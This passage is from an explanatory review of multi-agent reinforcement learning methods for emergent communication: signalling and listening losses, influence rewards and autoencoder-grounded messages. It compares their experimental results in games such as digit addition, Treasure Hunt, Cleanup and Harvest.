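The listening loss can make the listener play worse at first, but it gives the speaker a reason to signal. In the 70% coin example, the loss might push the listener to bet heads 90% of the time after A and 70% after B. While the speaker is still babbling, the listener would then win 62% of its bets instead of 70%.

But the speaker's messages now affect the reward. If the speaker sends A for heads and B for tails, the pair wins 72% of its bets, compared with only 52% under the opposite code. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore favour the first code. Once the speaker is reliable, the listener can earn more by betting tails after B.

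The signalling loss acts on the speaker instead. If a speaker with two symbols met the target of half the maximum entropy, its symbols could match the coin 89% of the time. Following the symbol is worthwhile above 70%, so a listener trained only on reward would then gain by following it. However, the speaker might use its symbols to report something other than the coin.

Each agent can compute its own loss using only its own network and experience, so neither needs access to the other's policy. However, researchers must tune λ, the target, and the weights of the signalling, listening and cross-entropy losses. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* criticizes the method for needing a lot of adjustment for each task.

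### Paying the speaker for influence

Jaques and colleagues took a different approach and paid the speaker for changing what listeners do. The speaker's message policy learns from the total reward

r = αe + βc

where e is the reward from the environment, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights. The influence reward adds up the effect of the speaker's message m on every other agent j:

c = Σ D( p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) )

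Here sⱼ is the listener's situation, including its memory, and aⱼ is its next action. The first distribution is the listener's policy after the actual message, and the second is its average policy over the messages the speaker might have sent. In a given situation, the average of c over many messages equals the mutual information between message and action, so c is closely related to CIC.

The listener's action policy learns only from the environment's reward, so this method, unlike the positive-listening loss, never rewards an agent just for reacting to messages.

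The speaker has to know how the listener would have responded to other messages. In their communication experiment, Jaques and colleagues got this from the listener's own policy. For influence through actions, they also had agents learn models of one another, which removes the need for access to another agent's policy but makes the reward depend on the model's accuracy.

#### Influence without information

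Eccles and colleagues point out that, for a fixed listener, the speaker can maximize its influence even if its messages are unrelated to what it sees. In the fair-coin game, if the listener always bets heads on A and tails on B, and the speaker sends both symbols equally often regardless of what it sees, the listener's average policy is to bet each side half the time. Every message then moves the listener's policy by ln 2 from that average.

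| Speaker | Influence reward per message | Bets won |
|---|---|---|
| Sends A for heads and B for tails | 0.69 | 100% |
| Sends A or B at random | 0.69 | 50% |
| Sends B for heads and A for tails | 0.69 | 0% |

The influence reward is identical for all three speakers, so only the environment's reward can distinguish them. As with CIC, averaging over the speaker's policy for the particular coin it had seen would change the result, and only the random speaker would receive any influence reward.

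Jaques and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this objection. They expect influential messages to be useful because a listener can ignore messages and learns only from the environment's reward, so it should respond only to messages that help it. They add that a speaker in repeated games gains nothing by lying, because it would lose its influence over time, but they acknowledge that this may not hold if agents meet only once.

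This argument describes where training should end better than how it gets there. If the listener in the table faces the random speaker, it will eventually learn that the symbols are useless and stop responding. The speaker then has no influence whichever symbol it sends, so the influence reward doesn't help it learn to regain the listener's attention. Unless the environment's reward helps, the pair is back in the babbling equilibrium. When Eccles and colleagues tried an influence reward in a simple one-step game, the speaker seemed unable to gain any influence over the listener.

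The influence reward is more likely to help when listeners still respond to messages a little, perhaps because they are early in training. The positive-signalling loss can make messages informative even before any listener reacts to them.

### Irrelevant facts and useless reactions

Eccles and colleagues motivate their work with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which a cooperative speaker tries to be informative and relevant. Their signalling loss rewards only informativeness, since it counts information about anything in the speaker's history, including the last message it received or the number of steps since the game began. A speaker that sent A on odd steps and B on even steps could achieve a very low loss without reporting anything about the world.

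The two losses together do not solve this problem. Suppose the speaker sees a fair coin and also knows whether it is in a red or a blue room. The two rooms are equally likely, and the room has no bearing on the bet. The speaker uses A and B to report the room with 89% accuracy, and the listener always bets heads on A and tails on B. Both losses are then as low as they can be with two equally common symbols and two actions, yet the pair wins only half its bets, because the messages that determine those bets carry information about the room and not the coin.

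The signalling loss in this example doesn't favour the room over the coin, so a small task reward could decide between them. Sometimes, though, the loss favours the wrong fact. Suppose a lookout sees an enemy on 1% of steps and faces north or south equally often. It has two symbols, λ is 1 and the target is 0.35.

| What the lookout sends | Loss |
|---|---|
| A reliable alarm when an enemy appears | 0.06 |
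| Random symbols | −0.57 |
| The direction it is facing, reported with 89% accuracy | −0.69 |

The alarm is the only useful message, but it has the highest loss because the lookout sends the same symbol 99% of the time, so the entropy of its messages is 0.06 nats. Whether the lookout learns to send an alarm depends on how the loss compares with the reward for avoiding enemies. The loss differs by 0.76 between the first and last rows. Eccles and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 0.1 in one game and 0.001 in another, which would make the difference a penalty of about 0.08 or 0.0008 per step. More symbols would also help, since the lookout could then report both facts.

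Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most policies that do well on their losses earn little reward, and that this is more of a problem for the listener's loss than the speaker's. They intend the losses only to get agents to start using the channel, and rely on reinforcement learning to find a useful code. This is sensible, but it depends on the task reward being strong enough to redirect the agents afterwards.

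*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* has a similar difficulty. Its speakers compress what they see into a message, and the loss is the squared error when a decoder reconstructs the original representation from that message. This ties messages to the speaker's observations, so reporting the time alone would not keep the loss low. But the loss gives the speaker no reason to prefer useful details. The paper acknowledges that its agents communicate what they observe indiscriminately, and that the method may fail when they need to be selective.

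### Measuring what training has rewarded

When a loss directly rewards informative messages, finding them mainly shows that the loss worked. Finding them in agents trained only on task reward is some evidence that the messages are useful, though shared hidden layers can produce the same result.

Under these losses, a speaker with high mutual information between its messages and its history is still signalling, and a listener with a high CIC is still responding. But signalling no longer implies that another agent is listening, and neither signalling nor responding implies that the messages help. Lowe and colleagues warned that their measures might be exploitable and recommended using several to avoid overfitting to any one of them.

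When a loss rewards informative messages or attentive listening, evidence of communication should come from a measure that the loss does not directly reward. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* reports how much reward its agents gain from having a communication channel. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also uses the gain in reward to quantify listening.

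Even the gain in reward needs a suitable comparison. An auxiliary loss on the messages can change hidden layers that the agent also uses to choose actions, so agents might play better for reasons unrelated to communication. Jaques and colleagues saw something like this when they trained agents to predict one another's actions, which improved the reward somewhat even when the agents received no influence reward.

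A good control would train agents with the same losses but scramble their messages. The speakers would still learn to send informative messages and the listeners would still learn to react, so their scores would show how much signalling and listening the losses produce by themselves. However, reacting to noise could lower the listeners' reward and exaggerate the benefit of a working channel. Researchers should therefore also include agents trained with no channel and no listening loss.

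Another option is to switch the losses off once agents have begun to communicate and continue training on task reward alone. If the messages are useful, the reward should preserve the code. Otherwise, the reward does not train the listener to keep responding to them, and an entropy bonus would gradually push the speaker back to random messages.

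## What the added losses changed in experiments

Eccles and colleagues tested their signalling and listening losses in two games. One is simple enough that they could calculate, at any point in training, how much each agent stood to gain from the channel. The other is a situated environment in which agents move around a map for hundreds of steps.

### Adding two digits

In the simpler game, the speaker sees a picture of a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees the symbol and a picture of another digit, and must name the sum of the two digits, from 0 to 18. Both agents earn 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A listener that ignores the symbol can use its own digit to narrow the answer to ten about equally likely sums, so it earns about 0.1 on average. Any pair that reliably earns more must be communicating.

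Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs in each setting and called a run good if the final average reward was above 0.2.

| Added to the task reward | Good runs | 95% interval | Average reward in good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0–7% | – |
| Influence reward | 0% | 0–7% | – |
| Listening loss | 88% | 76–94% | 0.92 |
| Signalling loss | 98% | 90–100% | 0.99 |
| Both losses | 100% | 93–100% | 0.98 |

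No pair learned to communicate on task reward alone. When either loss was added, most pairs did, and their rewards were far above the threshold. A pair that used the same symbol for two digits could get an average reward of at most about 0.9, so the average of 0.92 with the listening loss suggests that some pairs never fully separated the ten digits. Using both losses did not clearly improve on the signalling loss alone, since 98% and 100% differ by a single run.

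The complete failure without an added loss is a little surprising. Babbling is hardest to escape when the listener has one clearly best action if it ignores the messages. Here it has ten answers that are about equally good, so even a slightly informative symbol would be worth following. The entropy bonus doesn't explain the failure either, because Eccles and colleagues tried bonuses from 0 to 0.3 for both messages and actions, and the agents never did better than agents without a channel.

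A likelier obstacle is that the first improvements are tiny. Suppose a speaker matches its symbol to a fair coin with probability ½ + s, and a listener follows the symbol with probability ½ + l. They win a share of their bets equal to:

½ + 2sl

If s and l are both 0.01, the pair wins 50.02% of the time. Reinforcement learning would have to detect that improvement among the random outcomes of individual games. But if an added loss raises l to 0.2, each percentage point of accuracy that the speaker gains raises the pair's win rate by 0.4 points instead of 0.02, which makes the speaker's learning signal twenty times as strong.

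### Speaker power and listener power

Eccles and colleagues measured this effect with two quantities. Listener power is the reward the best possible listener could earn with the current speaker's messages, minus the most it could earn without messages. Speaker power is the reward the best possible speaker could earn with the current listener, minus what a speaker would earn by sending random symbols.

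The names are slightly confusing because each agent's power depends on what the other agent has learned. In the coin game, listener power is s, since a perfect listener wins ½ + s of its bets and a listener without messages wins half. Speaker power is l, so a speaker has power only if the listener responds to symbols, regardless of how good the speaker's current messages are.

With no added loss, both quantities stayed low throughout training. With the listening loss, speaker power rose first and listener power followed. With the signalling loss, listener power rose first. (One sentence in the paper says that the signalling loss gives the speaker a stronger learning signal, but the results and the rest of the argument show that this should be the listener.)

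The initial rise in each case is unsurprising, because a loss that makes listeners react to symbols usually gives a speaker something to gain, and a loss that makes messages informative usually helps a listener. The later rise is better evidence that each loss makes learning easier for the other agent. The listening loss doesn't reward a speaker for being informative, so when listener power increased in those runs, the speaker must have learned from the task reward.

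### Treasure Hunt

The larger game's map has one horizontal tunnel along the top and another along the bottom. Four vertical tunnels lead down from the top tunnel and stop just short of the bottom one, and a treasure lies at the lower end of one of them. The collector starts in the top tunnel and can reach the treasure, but it sees only a five-by-five square around itself, so on its own it would have to search the vertical tunnels one by one. The finder walks along the bottom tunnel and can soon see the treasure but can't reach it. Each agent can send one of five symbols at every step.

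When the collector reaches the treasure, both agents earn a reward of 1 and a new treasure appears in a random tunnel. An episode lasts 500 steps. To decide in which runs the agents had learned a useful code, Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs without a channel. The best pair earned 13, so the researchers counted a run as good if its reward was higher than that.

| Added to the task reward | Good runs | Average reward, good runs | Average reward, all runs |
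|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 14.67 | 12.45 |
| Signalling loss | 84% | 14.69 | 14.22 |
| Listening loss | 64% | 14.95 | 13.94 |
| Both losses | 94% | 15.41 | 15.14 |

The threshold is strict, because if the channel made no difference, a new run would have a 1 in 51 chance of beating the best of 50 others. We would then expect about one good run in 50. Agents with no added loss had 14 good runs, so some pairs did learn to communicate by themselves.

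The signalling loss made communication three times as common but left the average reward of good runs almost unchanged. Agents trained with both losses earned more in their good runs than agents trained with neither, and the margins of error (0.14 with both losses and 0.29 with none) are small enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Over all runs, the two losses together raised the average reward by about 22%.

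Many pairs still settled on a poor code. In some pairs, the finder reported on only one tunnel and left the collector to search the other three. To improve such a code, the finder would have to start reporting on another tunnel and the collector would have to understand the new report, which is much the same problem the agents faced at the beginning. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that their losses help agents find some useful code but don't fully solve this problem.

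#### Overriding the messages

The finder chooses its symbols and its movements from the same hidden layers, and the signalling loss rewards it for sending informative symbols. A correlation between its symbols and the treasure would therefore be weak evidence that the collector responded to the symbols. To test whether it did, Eccles and colleagues took control of the channel.

They chose two runs trained with both losses, the one with the median reward and the one with the highest. After the first 100 steps of an episode, they replaced every message with the symbol most strongly associated with a particular tunnel. They then timed how long the collector took to reach a square in that tunnel just short of where the treasure would come into view.

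| Run | Ordinary messages | Constant symbol for the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Median reward | 100.6 steps | 36.1 steps |
| Highest reward | 85.4 steps | 41.3 steps |

The collector arrived much sooner in both runs, and it could not have been reacting to the sight of the treasure. This is strong evidence of listening, although the ordinary arrival times don't show how long the collector would take without guidance, because they include many occasions when the treasure was elsewhere and the finder's messages gave it no reason to visit that tunnel. Repeating the test with a constant symbol for a different tunnel would show whether the collector responded to the symbol's meaning or was just more decisive when the messages stopped changing.

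### Could anyone read the codes?

Eccles and colleagues also recorded where the treasure was each time the finder sent a symbol. The table shows the most informative symbols in the two runs, with the tunnels numbered from left to right.

| Run | Symbol | Tunnel 1 | Tunnel 2 | Tunnel 3 | Tunnel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reward | 2 | 6% | 5% | 14% | 75% |
| Median reward | 0 | 12% | 8% | 35% | 46% |
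| Highest reward | 3 | 56% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Highest reward | 0 | 8% | 12% | 32% | 48% |
| Highest reward | 2 | 12% | 15% | 29% | 44% |

In the median run, the finder walks to the rightmost tunnel, stays there and reports whether it contains treasure, mostly by sending symbol 2 when it does. The best-scoring finder seems to report on several tunnels. Symbol 3 points to the left and symbols 0 and 2 point to the right, but none identifies a tunnel with much confidence.

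If the treasure is equally common in all four tunnels, the clearest symbol in the median run shifts an observer's beliefs by about 0.58 nats. No symbol in the best run exceeds 0.24 nats, yet that pair earned more, possibly because the collector has a memory and can combine several symbols, so a table of single symbols doesn't show everything it learns. The median pair may also have earned less because its code mainly describes one tunnel, and even a perfectly clear report on that tunnel is not very useful when the treasure is in another.

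This suggests a trade-off between readability and reward but doesn't establish one. Two runs can differ for many reasons, and Eccles and colleagues chose these two for their rewards. A much better test would be to calculate the mutual information between symbols and treasure locations in all 50 runs and compare it with the rewards.

The signalling loss may itself have made the codes harder to read. If a finder meets its entropy target with one preferred symbol and uses the other four equally often, it sends the preferred one only about 79% of the time. But the loss had a small weight, so it may have affected the final code only slightly.

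The collector's movements are also hard to interpret one step at a time. After symbol 2 in the median run, it moved up on 48% of steps, right on 32%, down on 17% and left on 3%. When a message reports treasure at the bottom of a tunnel, a collector in the wrong tunnel has to climb out first, so the same message can lead to three different movements, depending on where the collector is. The override test avoids this problem because it measures where the collector eventually goes.

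### The influence reward in Cleanup and Harvest

The influence reward never produced a good run in the digit game, although Eccles and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 10. It did not significantly improve results in Treasure Hunt either. Jaques and colleagues, who proposed the reward, had reported much better results in two other games.

Both games have five agents, each with its own reward, and an agent earns 1 for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so agents that pick them too quickly leave fewer for everyone. Agents can also give up a little of their own reward to fine each other. The games are social dilemmas because an individual can gain by exploiting the others, but the group does better if everyone cooperates.

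Jaques and colleagues tested influence through messages and through ordinary actions. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 89 | 485 |
| Rewarded for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Rewarded for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Rewarded for influence through actions, estimated with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

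The standard agents had no message channel, so comparing them with the agents in the second row does not isolate the effect of the influence reward. To isolate it, Jaques and colleagues trained agents that had a channel but received only the environment's reward. The influence agents learned faster than these agents and earned significantly more reward for most of training in both games. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the message policy on the influence reward alone.

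These results come from the best settings the researchers found, with five random seeds each. They left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because an idle agent makes it easier for the other four to harvest sustainably and so inflates the total. Excluding those runs is reasonable, and the influence agents still did best when the researchers lowered each group's score to account for inequality between its members.

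#### Evidence about the messages

Agents trained with the influence reward had higher speaker consistency (SC) than agents that had the same channel but were trained without that reward. Jaques and colleagues take this to mean that the influence agents' messages describe the agents' own actions less ambiguously. Higher SC is at most evidence of signalling, and the researchers' normalised version of SC can also be high for an agent whose behaviour hardly varies.

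Instantaneous coordination (IC) was close to zero without the influence reward. With the reward, IC was high only during the influential moments described earlier, which made up fewer than 10% of steps.

The researchers selected these moments by how much the message changed the listener's policy, then measured how closely the listener's actions followed the messages. That selection alone should raise IC somewhat, so the direct measure of influence is better evidence that listeners sometimes responded.

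Jaques and colleagues also checked whether agents benefited from listening. They sampled 100 combinations of settings and random seeds for each game and found that agents more influenced by messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Useful messages could explain this, but so could good training settings that made agents both more responsive and better at collecting apples. Changing the messages in the trained groups and measuring the loss of reward would distinguish the two explanations.

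Messages may not have been essential, because agents rewarded for influence through actions scored slightly higher in both games. In one Cleanup run, movement in effect became a signal, because such an agent moved only when it was going after an apple. When it set off towards an apple that a second agent couldn't see, the second agent could tell from this movement that there was an apple in that direction.

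### Why the influence reward worked in some games and failed in others

The digit game requires the speaker to send specific information, because responding to the symbols can't raise the reward unless they depend on the speaker's digit. Cleanup and Harvest may be less demanding, because agents can also benefit from coordinating when they clean or where they harvest. Even an arbitrary symbol could help with that, just as a random signal helps players choose between the opera and the fight. An agent that learned to influence others might therefore improve the group's reward before its messages described anything.

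This explanation also fits Treasure Hunt, where the collector needs to know where the treasure is and gains little from an arbitrary signal. However, nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly.

Shared hidden layers may have helped in Cleanup and Harvest too. The agents there use the same layers to act and to send messages, so their symbols could correlate with their plans before anything rewarded them for signalling. Listeners would then have had something useful to respond to. The speaker in the digit game takes no other actions, so its symbols would not become informative this way. But the agents in Treasure Hunt also shared layers between messages and actions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

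Another possible explanation is that the two groups tuned the method differently. Jaques and colleagues settled on influence weights of about 2.8 in Cleanup and 4.8 in Harvest, while the largest weight that Eccles and colleagues tried in Treasure Hunt was 1. The weights are not strictly comparable because the games give different rewards, but a wider search in Treasure Hunt might have helped. Too narrow a search is unlikely to explain the result in the digit game, where the weights tried went up to 10.

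The higher reward in Cleanup and Harvest might not be due to the messages at all, since the influence reward could also have changed the hidden layers the agents use to choose actions. Jaques and colleagues do not report a control with scrambled messages, which would show how large this effect is.

### Messages that describe what the speaker sees

*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* independently tests the signalling and listening losses in three games. It compares agents trained with these losses to agents whose messages come from an autoencoder that compresses the speaker's observation, agents that learn their messages from task reward alone, and agents with no channel.

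- **CIFAR.** Two agents each see a photograph from one of ten categories, exchange messages for five steps, and then try to name the category of the other's photograph.
- **RedBlueDoors.** Two agents with a very small field of view earn 1 if they open a red door and then a blue one. If the blue door opens first, they earn nothing.
- **FindGoal.** Three agents search a grid for the same goal. They all get there eventually, so the researchers measured how many steps this took.

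The table also includes agents that simply broadcast a rounded-off copy of the last hidden layer of their action network.

| Source of the messages | CIFAR reward | RedBlueDoors reward | FindGoal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Task reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Task reward and both losses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Hidden layer of the action network | 0.129 | 0.714 | 160.0 |
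| Autoencoder | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

The losses helped a great deal in RedBlueDoors and slightly in CIFAR. In FindGoal, their advantage over having no channel was well within the margin of error. The autoencoder did better in all three games.

The researchers also report the gain in reward from adding a channel, as a measure of listening. In RedBlueDoors, it was −0.030 with task reward alone, 0.552 with the two losses and 0.807 with the autoencoder. In CIFAR, the gains were 0.017, 0.060 and 0.266. The CIFAR gains match the rewards in the table, but the RedBlueDoors gains do not. Subtracting the reward without a channel from the RedBlueDoors rewards in the table gives 0.051, 0.606 and 0.861, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The ranking is the same either way, but the negative figure is not good evidence that a channel trained on task reward alone did any harm.

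In all three games, the agents that broadcast a hidden layer did about as well as those trained with the two losses, even though nothing rewarded them for signalling. Their messages were informative because training had shaped the action network, as with the untrained messages in the payoff tables. In these games, listeners could use that information because they couldn't see everything the speaker saw.

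The comparison may somewhat understate how well the losses work, because they are sensitive to their weights and the hyperparameter search that the paper describes covers only optimizer settings. The CIFAR result is particularly far from the near-perfect scores in the digit game, but photographs are harder to recognize than handwritten digits, and each agent had to both speak and listen.

#### Adding reinforcement learning

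Eccles and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to turn an informative code into a useful one. The autoencoder experiments give some reason to doubt that this always happens. Training a message policy by reinforcement learning on top of the autoencoder's representation lowered rewards in CIFAR and RedBlueDoors and left them about the same in FindGoal. Neither longer training nor alternating between the two objectives helped.

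The new policy had to learn which symbols to send for each representation, rather than just make small corrections to a working code. The result shows that reinforcement learning can fail to find a good code even when it starts from informative representations. It leaves open whether reinforcement learning would spoil a code that listeners already understood.

The autoencoder's messages were also partly readable. The researchers grouped about 4,000 messages from RedBlueDoors by similarity and looked at the scenes that accompanied them. One group appeared when neither agent could see a door, and another when the red door was open. The researchers judged these groups by eye, but the agents that sent these messages also earned the most reward, which makes a general conflict between readability and reward less likely.

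### More agents and mixed motives

Eccles and colleagues tested only pairs of agents that shared a reward. They left open whether the losses would help agents with partly conflicting interests, since an agent that signals or listens is easier to exploit through the channel. They also suggested trying the losses with more agents and larger channels. Little later work appears to do this with the original losses, and much of the recent research uses only one of them, changes it, or uses signalling and listening only as measures. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for example, applies such measures to teams of three.

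*Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extended the signalling loss to messages made of continuous numbers. The loss usually improved learning, and in one comparison agents did best when it alone trained their messages. In a game called Negotiation, however, learning was unstable, and the agents' code switched between helping and not helping. These switches did not show in the average over runs.

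*Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) implemented the listening loss alongside its own method, which trains agents to distinguish matching from non-matching samples. In a predator-prey game, predators trained with the contrastive method captured more prey than those trained with any other method tested. This result, like the autoencoder's, suggests that rewarding agents for reacting to messages is not the most effective way to get them to communicate.

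#### Paying for influence that helps

*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) adapts the influence reward for four agents that each have a private supply of items. An agent receives a reward of 1 for consuming an item. It can instead explore, which earns nothing immediately but can eventually increase everyone's supply. Exploration is certain to succeed only if at least two agents explore at the same time.

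The researchers tested three kinds of influence reward. The first rewards a speaker for changing another agent's policy, much as Jaques and colleagues did. The second multiplies that change by the reward the influenced agent receives, and the third rewards the speaker for raising the influenced agent's expected future reward.

In the fair-coin game, the original method gives truthful, random and always-wrong speakers the same reward of 0.69 per message. Multiplying that by the listener's reward would change this. If the listener gets 1 for a won bet and 0 for a lost one, the three speakers would get 0.69, 0.35 and 0, which would give a speaker a reason to send accurate messages.

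This version also earned the group the highest total reward. All three kinds of influence agent did better than agents that received only a reward for curiosity, which in turn did better than standard agents. But each result averages only three training runs, and the researchers didn't measure what the messages conveyed or the effect of changing them. The influence agents may have communicated better, or the extra reward may have helped them learn in some other way.

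#### Language models that vote on an imposter

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a game in which agents discuss which of them is an imposter and then vote. The agents use ordinary language, so they don't have to invent a code, but they still have to learn what to say and what to believe.

Reinforcement learning alone improved on the original models. But when it started from a model that had already learned to identify imposters, the model soon lost this ability and voted for every agent with equal probability. Adding a listening loss greatly raised success rates, and adding a reward for helpful statements raised them further.

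Even without the reward for speaking, agents learned to share their suspicions during the discussion. This resembles the digit game, where training the listener gave the speaker a reason to become informative. But Eccles and colleagues reward a listener for reacting to messages in any way, whereas the listening loss here helps agents work out who the imposter is, which they also need to know to win.
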